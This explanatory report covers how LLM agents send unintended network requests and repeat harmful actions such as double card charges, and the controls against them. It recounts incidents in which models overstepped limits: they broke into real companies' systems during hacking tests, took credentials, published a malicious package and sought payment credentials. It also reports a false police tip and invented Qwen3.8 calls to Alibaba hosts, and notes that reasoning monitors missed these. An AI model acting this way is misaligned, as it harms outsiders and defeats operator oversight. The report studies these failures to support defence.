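# Unintended Network Calls and Destructive Retries by LLM Agents, and the Runtime Controls That Constrain Them

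## What happens when an agent makes a network call, and how can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Many of these actions, such as searching the web, installing a package, sending an email or charging a card, involve sending a request to another computer over a network and waiting for a response. Most requests go to the right place and take effect once, but some go to places nobody intended, and some repeat or escalate an action that should have happened once or not at all. Both failures can occur without an attacker. Programmers faced versions of them long before language models existed, and the main controls in use today (egress filters, idempotency keys and rate limits) come largely from that earlier work.

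### One card charge, step by step

A language model cannot reach a network by itself. It produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. After a tool call, the harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so developers often bound the loop as well. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits and budgets among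 the usual bounds.

Suppose the task is to charge a customer $40 for an invoice. The call then goes through these steps:

1. The model outputs a tool call with the name of the charging tool, the customer and the amount.
2. The harness reads the call and runs the tool, which is an ordinary function that some developer wrote.
3. The function uses the payment company's client library, a package that turns the function's arguments into a web request and attaches the credentials.
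4. The request leaves the agent's environment and crosses the network to the payment service.
5. The service charges the card and records the payment.
6. A reply travels back. The library converts it into a value, the tool converts the value into text, and the harness appends the text to the prompt.

Only step 5 has a side effect, meaning a lasting change outside the agent. The system can safely start over if something breaks before that step, but after it, $40 has already moved. The model works only from the text that arrives in step 6, which after a failure may be little more than the word "timeout".

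Stripe's documentation page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes payment tools that agents can use through MCP, an open protocol for connecting models to outside services. One tool, `stripe_api_write`, handles many different changes, from creating an invoice to issuing a refund. Stripe can require a person to approve a refund in its dashboard before it goes through. The user must then tell the agent to try the refund again, so a control that refused every repeated call would break this procedure.

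### Four places that can send the charge again

Suppose no reply to the $40 charge arrives. Any of four software layers, including the model, can then send the charge again.

The client library sits closest to the network. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the company's libraries can resend a failed request automatically, waiting longer after each failure. The number of retries depends on the library, its version and how the developer configures it. A function that charges a customer can therefore send several requests per call, even if the developer wrote no retry code.

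The function often runs inside a tool wrapper, code that handles errors from many tools in the same way. The agent framework LangChain supplies one that, by default, retries a failed tool call up to twice. It does this for "all unclassified exceptions", so unless the developer narrows that setting, the wrapper retries a charge that times out just as it would a search.

The agent runtime is software that keeps a long run going through crashes by recording finished steps and rerunning unfinished ones. This recovery process can repeat a finished action even when the network has worked perfectly. Temporal's *Error handling*, from the maker of one such runtime, gives the standard case, in which a worker process completes an action but crashes before reporting the result. The runtime has no record of the completion, so it runs the action again. LangChain's *Durable Execution* describes a related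 hazard, in which a workflow that resumes after an interruption replays steps from an earlier starting point rather than continuing from the line where it stopped.

The model is the last layer that can retry. When LangChain's wrapper runs out of retries, by default it returns the error text to the model, which may then output the same tool call again. Every layer below handles this as a new call. The model may also change the call, such as by rewording a description or choosing a different tool, which ordinary retry code does not do. Retries compound across layers because each retry at a higher layer restarts the retries below it.

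Copies can also arise outside the agent, when the network or a message queue delivers one request twice, which engineers call redelivery. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) points out that redelivery never produces an error, so nothing in the agent's loop triggers a check.

### Two failures, neither of them an attack

An unintended network call is a request that the task did not require and the operator did not expect, whether or not it causes harm. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* reports a mild example in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contacts an Anthropic address and fetches a configuration file from GitHub at start-up. An operator who had thought only about the task would not anticipate these requests. The installed software makes them without a tool call, so reviewing the model's tool calls would not reveal them.

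A destructive retry is a repeated or escalated attempt that causes harm. Repeating a card charge is therefore a destructive retry, while repeating a search is not. An attempt is escalated when the agent responds to a failure with a stronger action, such as deleting the record that blocked it and then trying again.

In an attack, someone else chooses the agent's action, though the resulting traffic can look just like an accident. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction between attacks and accidents. It separates the risks of adversarial data from the risk that models take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Its examples of the latter are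 specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its purpose) and misaligned objectives, which are less ordinary than a retry that makes a second charge after a timeout.

A list of causes from the AI developer Anthropic comes closer to everyday failures. It separates honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, from prompt injection. Anthropic adds that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That works well enough for a request to the wrong place. It is harder to apply to a double charge, because the second request is the right one to send if the first failed, and somebody has to find out whether it did.

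### Lost request or lost acknowledgement?

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post on Stripe's engineering blog, lists three points at which a call can fail. The connection may never open, the server may fail partway through the work, or the connection may drop after the server finishes but before it can reply. If the connection never opened, the client (the program that sent the request) can safely try again. In the other two cases, the client has no way to determine from the failure alone whether the server finished the work.

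An error message does not always show whether an operation took effect. When Stripe rejects a request for an invalid credential or for exceeding a rate limit, it does so before the operation begins, so no money has moved. But after status code 500, the general server error, the operation may have had side effects anyway. Stripe therefore tells developers to treat that code as indeterminate, and an agent that assumes every error means nothing happened will sometimes be wrong.

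The hardest case is a call that gets no response, because the client can't tell whether the service acted on it. Suppose a tool that charges a card waits 30 seconds and reports a timeout. The request may have been lost on the way to the service, or the service may have charged the card but its acknowledgement was lost on the way back. Ding and Freedman add in *RPCs and Failure*, a Princeton lecture on calls between computers, that a crashed server and a very slow one may also look identical to the client. Extra acknowledgements don't remove the uncertainty, since the last message in any exchange can itself be lost.

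So no rule based on the timeout alone can do the right thing in both cases, because the evidence is the same in each. Li calls two hidden outcomes observation-equivalent when they give the same chance of each response and the same result for any query made before the effect becomes visible. A timeout fits three observation-equivalent outcomes: the service never ran the request, it ran the request but the reply got lost, or the request is still in progress and will take effect later (a late commit).

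Li also checked whether language models pick up some clue that the theory overlooks. The experiment used matched pairs of worlds with simulated services. The request timed out in both worlds of a pair, but the service had carried it out in only one. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in both worlds in 87% of 136 pairs. Two independent runs of the same world agreed 82% of the time, so the agents behaved no more differently across the two worlds than within one. This is partly because the simulator was built to return byte-identical replies in both worlds. Still, the result rules out a leak through some other channel, and it means that even a better model cannot tell from the error whether the request was carried out.

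If the request for the $40 charge was lost, retrying is right, because the customer owes $40 and has paid nothing. If only the acknowledgement was lost, retrying charges the customer a second $40. Giving up after a lost request leaves the invoice unpaid. Giving up after a lost acknowledgement leaves the customer correctly charged, but the agent may report a failure, and a colleague who believes the report may charge the card again by hand. A refund returns the money but doesn't undo the double charge, and Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

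Whether a duplicate call is worse than a missing one depends on the action. A second charge angers a customer. A second alert wastes a few seconds of an on-call engineer's time, while a missing one may leave a service down all night. With a payment, the agent can often avoid guessing by querying the payment record before it retries, but that check can miss a charge that commits afterward.

### At least once, at most once, exactly once

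Engineers who design calls between computers use three terms for the possible guarantees. The table shows what each term means for the card charge, using definitions from University of Washington lecture slides.

| Guarantee | If the caller receives a success reply | If the caller receives a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At-least-once | The charge happened one or more times | It may have happened, possibly several times |
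| At-most-once | The charge happened once | It happened once or not at all |
| Exactly-once | The charge happened once | The call never ends this way |

Under at-least-once semantics, a client resends a request until it receives an answer. Ding and Freedman give the example of a $10 bank debit. The server makes the debit but the acknowledgement is lost, so the client resends the request and the server debits the account again, for a total of $20. They consider this acceptable when requests only read data or when the application can handle duplicates itself.

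At-most-once execution needs a server that recognises duplicate requests and returns the earlier reply without doing the work again. In Ding and Freedman's version, the client attaches a unique identifier to each request and reuses it when resending. The server needs the identifier because a request's contents can't show whether it is a retry or a customer deliberately buying the same $40 item twice. Idempotency keys apply the same idea in modern web services.

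Exactly-once combines the two. The client keeps resending, the server filters out duplicates, and both write enough to disk to recover from a crash. Ding and Freedman add that this works only if the action has no effect outside the system. Their example is a cash machine that crashes just before or just after dispensing $100. The machine dispenses the cash and logs it in separate steps, so after a restart it cannot tell from the log whether it dispensed the cash.

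Product documentation uses these terms more loosely. Temporal's *Activity Definition* says that an action with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", then warns that it may run several times. The guarantee covers the runtime's record, so a customer could still be charged twice. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide to Amazon's runtime for long workflows, makes at-least-once the default and recommends at-most-once for charging a card. That setting applies to each attempt separately, so AWS also advises turning off retries, and says the combination makes the step run exactly once. It actually makes the step run at most once, because if the process dies after the runtime logs the start of the step but before the charge goes out, the customer is not charged and the step is not retried.

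The main controls act at different points along the path of the charge. An egress filter allows or blocks each request as it leaves the agent's environment, but a filter that permits the payment service will normally let a second $40 charge through just like the first. The receiving service uses an idempotency key to carry out a repeated request only once, but the key doesn't stop a request that should never have been sent. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period.

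## How do agents come to send requests nobody intended?

Most unintended requests start from a wrong assumption about where the agent is running or what it can reach. The operator thinks a test machine has no internet connection, the agent mistakes a real company for a fictional one, or nobody remembers that other software on the machine also makes network calls. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the follow-up reports it published over the next ten weeks. Anthropic was reporting on its own Claude models, mostly in tests, so the reports are better evidence of how such requests arise than of how often they do.

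### Requests the model did not choose

Claude Code's start-up calls are one example of a common pattern. Installed software checks for updates, reports usage statistics and downloads the packages it depends on. An agent adds to this traffic whenever it installs something, because one install command can start dozens of downloads and run code that came with the packages. The model outputs one tool call and the harness records one command, but the network log lists many addresses that don't appear in the agent's transcript (the record of the model's outputs and the results it received).

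An agent can also send an unintended request to a service inside the company's own network. Companies usually protect the network's boundary, but many services behind it, such as databases and administration pages, accept requests from any machine inside, including the employee laptop or company server where an agent runs. Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests, and an old configuration file contains the address of the live customer database. The tests connect to that database, and a test that begins by emptying its tables empties the real ones. Many cloud servers can also query an internal address that returns the server's own credentials, so a stray request there may put credentials for other systems into the agent's transcript. When an outsider tricks a server into making requests like these, security engineers call it server-side request forgery. An agent can make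 the same requests by accident if it uses the wrong address, and a filter on traffic to the internet won't block them because they stay inside the network.

Such a mistake can do little damage when agents run on separate machines. The tests in Anthropic's July report ran on dedicated infrastructure without access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data, but when the tests went wrong, they harmed outsiders.

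### Tests that were supposed to be offline

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use them to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so the models ran without the filters that normally block misuse. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

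Anthropic discovered this by reviewing old transcripts. It began looking after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 23 Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. By July 30 it had reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

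That review missed an incident. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff came across that set and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

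Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run that might have had internet access, whether or not it did, so this isn't the rate at which models misuse an open connection. Gaps in test environments seem to be more common than break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, mentions "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that models had used in other evaluations. (A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running software safely.) None of the misconfigurations led to a compromise of outside systems.

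### The four incidents

| Model | Date | What led it out of the exercise | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | It could not abort its task | It broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Between April and July 2026 | The fictional target shared a name with a real company's website | It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
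| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 2026 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | It published a malicious package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Between April and July 2026 | It could not reach its fictional target | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

All four incidents needed the open connection, but something different led each model to use it. Opus 4.7 used it because the name Irregular had given the fictional company also belonged to an active website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found that the real company was reachable, and attacked it. Anthropic rated this incident's impact the most serious of the three it reported in July, since the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

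In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was a real company, and in two of them it went on to argue that a real company must then be part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's later analysis, the model mistakenly took the company to be in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A prompt that listed the permitted systems might therefore have prevented the incident, as Anthropic had suggested in July.

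Agents can also make mistakes when no misleading name is present. For example, Qwen3.8 models invented addresses that did not appear in any task.

In the other three incidents, the model sent outside requests after a step had failed. Developers generally want an agent to look for alternatives when this happens. A good coding agent, for example, tries another download site if the first is down. When the internal research model could not reach its target, it also looked for alternatives, but on a much larger scale, and it entered the systems of a company that had no connection to the exercise.

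Mythos 5 turned to a series of outside services that had nothing to do with the exercise. It was trying to win by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. To do that it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It could not find a free number, so it tried to pay for one, first with credentials for online payment services and then by looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it backtracked and registered through a free email provider.

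The package stayed public for about an hour, until PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic notes that the model had no prior information about the company. This was also a case of installed software making a call that nobody at the security company intended, though this software was hostile.

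Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and gives few details. The run might have ended before the break-in if the model had had a working way to give up. Test designers don't always provide one, because a model that can quit whenever a problem gets hard is difficult to measure.

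Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough time for someone to step in had anyone been watching the logs.

### Was the setup at fault, or the models?

In July Anthropic mostly blamed the setup, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means that a model acts as its developers and users would want. The models had been told to attack something and that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes a similar argument and adds that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

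By September, Anthropic had studied the first three incidents more closely and changed its mind. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). It also conceded that its July account had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

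Most of the evidence for the new view concerns Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and "NOT okay". It then concluded that someone had staged the environment, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections and the machines gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct. A model's training data ends well before people use the model, so the true date can easily look wrong to it. Mythos 5 never reconsidered its conclusion. When automated scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted actors.

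To test whether better evidence would have helped, Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the transcript and edited its input. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, the model had also noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests it was not sure it was in a simulation.

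In a second test, Anthropic showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier transcript. The fresh copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system. The gap suggests bias, though part of it could be the original model's ordinary trust in the prompt, since the fresh copies had presumably not seen the statement that there was no internet access. Ordinary trust is a weaker explanation for the first test, where the model still had the prompt but its actions barely changed as the evidence against the prompt grew.

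The internal research model was more careful. It spent a good deal of time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, but decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Later it noticed that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

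A simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario provides some firmer evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was a simulation.

The requests could get out because of how the environments were set up. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as planned. Closing the connection is the better first remedy because it works whatever the model concludes. Faults in the models explain why they continued for hours despite mounting evidence, and also made the incidents harder to find. Anthropic later tried a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage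 or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 run because the reasoning led it to the same false conclusion, that nothing was real. Anthropic's new safeguards include a classifier that blocks a tool call when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access.

But blaming the setup only makes sense if the environment was meant to be offline. Many agents need web access for their work, and for them, avoiding unintended requests depends much more on the model's judgement.

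### Live forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by agents with web access. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that a site had restricted to token holders or paying users, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

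One of the forms sent a false tip to the police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on Anthropic's report and the Philadelphia Police Department. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was on the department's website about unsolved murders, which has a form for tips. Sending a tip is a reasonable example task for such a page, so the model made one up. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

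The model sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. Until then, the department did not know that the tip came from an AI model. It had classed the message as spam, for reasons it has not explained, so homicide investigators never saw it. No control on the agent's side helped keep it from them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

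The model had not obviously broken its instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in and submitting a form. Anthropic had in effect written a list of prohibitions, which left anything not on the list allowed. The word "destructive" might also not cover a few polite sentences in a text box. An instruction to read pages and send nothing would have ruled out the submission even if nobody had thought of police tips in advance.

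The page would have been identical on a harmless copy of the website. But submitting a form on a live site is not practice, because somebody receives it.

Press reports add a second example, though the evidence is weaker. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic itself chose not to name the organisations involved. The department had not processed any of the applications when reviewers discovered them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments had failed to load. If so, the cause was the same as in several of the break-ins, where the agent lost its intended target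 and continued with the nearest real equivalent.

No person chose to send a murder tip or apply for a visa, and in that sense the agents were "acting on their own", as the New York Times put it in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). But that description leaves out how much the testers had contributed, at least in Philadelphia, where they had told a model to perform tasks on live pages picked at random.

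Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that the cut applies to all internal evaluations until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. According to the same article, Anthropic said its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as web search and operating a computer.

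If the connection really is closed this time, the decision should prevent a test from sending another false tip. It also makes the tests less realistic, since a saved copy of a website won't reproduce every broken page and unexpected form that an agent encounters on the live web. Customers' agents can't work under the same restriction, because booking a flight or ordering a part requires submitting a real form.

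## Why did Qwen3.8 models contact a server that no task had named?

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models sometimes send requests to web addresses that appear nowhere in their task. The models made up these addresses themselves, whereas in most of the break-ins described above, something in the exercise, such as a company's name or an unreachable target, had led the model outside it. Several teams have since measured how often and when this happens, making it the best-measured example of an unprompted call.

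The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. Many companies choose such models to keep their data in-house. Some of the invented addresses belonged to Alibaba's cloud service, so people suspected the models of sending data to Alibaba, their maker.

### The upload to Beijing

The suspicion spread widely after the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* on October 26, 2026. Cohere had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from August, on a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was asked to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, but instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read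 its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a bucket (a named storage area) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection, so the request never left it. Cohere said that on a developer's laptop, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed.

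Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, it calculated, 10 million agent turns a week would produce at most 100 such calls. This estimate assumes that ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

The upload would not have revealed much. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the command contained a fixed test string and none of the information that the model had just gathered about the machine. When VentureBeat, which published the article, later sent a request to the same address, Alibaba Cloud replied that the bucket did not exist, though it may still have existed when Cohere ran the test. *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (Le Recul, 2026) points out that someone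 else could claim an unused address like this one. That person would receive anything a model uploaded there, even if Alibaba had never had a use for the address.

Coverage of the incident includes no explanation from Alibaba. The company was not immediately available for comment when Cohere published, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). By October 27 it had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

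### Objections to Cohere's reading

Developers on X objected within hours. Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen and published no comparable results for other models, so its report could not show that Qwen was unusual. Some critics also thought the upload was part of the job. The task concerned downloads made with curl, a command-line tool for sending web requests, and an analyst writing a detection rule might well run a harmless version of the activity to see what it leaves in the logs. This is plausible, but as Franzen notes, the rule was supposed to detect someone downloading a file and then running it, and the model attempted an upload.

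Cohere had also tried to find out what triggered the behaviour by using prefilling, a technique in which researchers write the beginning of a model's output and let the model finish it many times. Constantin reports that Cohere gave the model the opening of a command it had written earlier and collected hundreds of endings. Between 23% and 36% of them contained the internal address that returns a cloud server's credentials. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox had none.

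Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common watchlist host was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that passes files along. If both figures are shares of all completions, most of the second increase came from the model writing far more addresses of every kind, since the fraction of addresses on the watchlist only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

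Prefilling also can't measure how often a model would do something unprompted, because the researchers have already begun the command, but it does show which addresses the model tends to produce once it needs one.

### Invented addresses outside the laboratory

Users had been seeing Alibaba addresses for about two months before Cohere published. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide for people who run models at home, collects several of their reports. In August, a user of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reported that 16 times in one session, the agent had named a documentation page but then requested signed links (long addresses with a built-in access code) on an Alibaba storage host called `routify-file-proxy-sg`. Another developer wrote a plugin to block such requests and recorded 367 of them from a modified copy of Flash-Next.

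Unlike the request in Cohere's main test, these are attempts to download a file, not upload one, and they go to a different host. Nearly all the later research concerns the downloads, so it provides less evidence about the upload to Beijing.

The addresses look real because they contain a date, a trace number and a request number, in a layout that a company's internal software might use for temporary files. Language models often produce convincing names for things that don't exist. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code-writing models in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the software package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models were invented. An invented address is a similar error, except that the harness may send a request to it immediately.

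In one project's bug report, which does not identify the model, an agent called its page-viewing tool 11 times on addresses of this kind, and the tool requested every one. The server returned an access-denied error page. The model had been working on an animated scene and mistook the error page for frames of it.

### What the follow-up studies measured

Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes research notes, summarised several teams' investigations of the behaviour. The teams' figures given here come from Foma's summary.

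Vals AI, a model evaluation company, searched its existing transcripts for requests to the Alibaba host. It found them from three Qwen3.8 models and from none of the Qwen3.7 models. Nobody had tried to provoke the behaviour in those runs, so the main objection to Cohere's prefilling does not apply. The dates in the invented addresses also fell in a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

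The security company Zenity repeated the prefilling on a larger scale, with 93,000 completions under varied prompts. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, or about 0.8%, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. If those two models account for the other 62,000 completions and produced the address at the same rate, it should have appeared about 500 times. Something therefore changed between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, and Vals AI's result suggests that the change came after 3.7.

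A third team, sai.science, reran the models in a sandbox. Flash-Next made up web addresses in 5 of 20 runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 3 of 20, though only a few of the requests went to the Alibaba host. The team saw no uploads in 170 runs. This doesn't contradict Cohere's findings, because at a rate below one call in 100,000, a team would need far more than 170 runs to expect even one upload.

In the most informative experiment, a team that publishes as forumai ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and faked a refusal when the model tried to fetch a page. In 74 runs (14.5%), the model then tried the Alibaba file proxy. The proxy's address appeared only in the tool call, and the model's reasoning in those runs never mentioned Alibaba, its cloud service or the name of the bucket. In about 30 of the runs the model planned to look for a cached copy of the page, in about 30 it planned to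 try a mirror (a duplicate site), and in ten it referred to a proxy in general terms.

The team also looked for the neurons, small computing units inside the network, whose activity leads the model to write this address. Switching them off while the model was reasoning made no real difference, with 17 of 128 runs contacting the host compared with 14 otherwise. Switching them off as the model wrote the address reduced the number to zero. So the model seems to choose the destination while writing the request, after planning.

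These rates range from under one in 100,000 to about one in seven, mainly because the teams counted different things. Cohere counted uploads among all calls in ordinary testing, and Zenity counted addresses in commands that somebody else had started. Every forumai run included a refused page, which appears to be a strong trigger.

### Backdoor or habit?

The requests have two possible explanations. Alibaba, or someone with access to its training process, may have deliberately trained the models to contact its servers, which would be a backdoor. Or the models may have learned to do this from their training environments without anyone intending it.

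Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains how training could create such a habit. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments, where earning a reward makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did along the way. If Alibaba's environments regularly stored files on Alibaba Cloud, a model could learn to look for or store files there wherever it was running. The file proxy's name, Routify, offers some support for this explanation. According to InsiderLLM, an Alibaba gateway that directs requests to models has the same name, although nothing public connects the gateway to the storage host.

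A backdoor built to collect information should send useful data to a place its builder controls, and the requests mostly did not do this. Foma reports that all 74 addresses in the forumai experiment followed one memorised pattern and that none contained any part of the page the model was trying to read. The upload to Beijing contained a test string. The strongest exception is the bug report about the animated scene, where one of the 11 addresses included a short fragment of script from the page's data. The project's author checked all 11 and found no other file content and no secrets.

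A habit, by contrast, should appear when the model's situation resembles its training, whether or not there is anything to steal. The downloads fit this well, since refused pages seem to trigger them and are common in web tasks. A habit should also produce other companies' addresses if those were common in the training data. A researcher writing as int8 made four models complete 100,000 curl commands each. The Qwen model in that test, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote OpenAI's address about as often as Alibaba's, which a backdoor planted by Alibaba would not explain. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model from a company without its own cloud service, also produced Alibaba Cloud addresses, but at a thirteenth of the Qwen model's rate. Because Qwen3.5-9B is older than the Qwen3.8 models, the test shows how training data can leave addresses in a model but not where the Qwen3.8 requests came from.

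The same data weaken Cohere's claim about credentials. Of the 226 completions that contained the internal cloud address, only four included a request for the part that gives out credentials. Many ordinary scripts use that address to look up other details about a server, such as its region. Cohere's model and prompts were different, so its claim could still be right.

Some of the most suspicious-sounding evidence doesn't help decide between a backdoor and a bad habit. The clean results from older models fit both, because Alibaba could have introduced either one with the 3.8 generation. The silence in the model's reasoning also fits both, because a designer would want a backdoor to be silent, and a model that has written the same kind of address thousands of times in training doesn't need to reason about it. The experiment on neurons shows where the behaviour is located in the model, but not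 how it got there.

Habit is therefore a much better explanation for the downloads. The upload is harder to judge because it is so rare and sai.science did not reproduce it. Someone trying out a channel before using it for real would also send a test string and check that it arrived. A leftover from training still seems more likely, because the bucket may never have existed and the model made no use of what it had learned about the machine. Cohere wrote that "we cannot answer whether this is deliberate or a leftover glitch from training".

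Cohere has also seen odd behavior in its own models. According to Сизов, its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that intent is very hard to determine and that models sometimes find creative ways to leave their sandboxes. Alibaba's developers could probably settle the question by comparing the addresses with their training records.

### The request that did carry information

Besides requesting invented addresses, the model in the forumai experiment sent the full address of its current page to r.jina.ai 47 times in those 512 runs. r.jina.ai is a public service that fetches web pages and converts them into text for agents. Trying it is reasonable when a site refuses a request, and many people use it on purpose, but its operator receives the full address, which can contain a customer number, a search term or an access code.

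So the request to a well-known, legitimate service revealed more than the request to Alibaba. Foma concludes that operators should rank such requests first by what they contain and only then by who owns the server. That seems right for a single request, but even an empty request carries some risk because it reveals the sender's network address and the time to the host. Whoever controls the host could also start replying to these accidental calls, and the replies could contain prompt injections.

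### What a monitor of the model's reasoning would miss

According to 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most troubled that the reasoning before the upload gave no sign of it. A monitor that reads the reasoning, like the one Anthropic tried after the break-ins, would therefore not have prevented the attempt.

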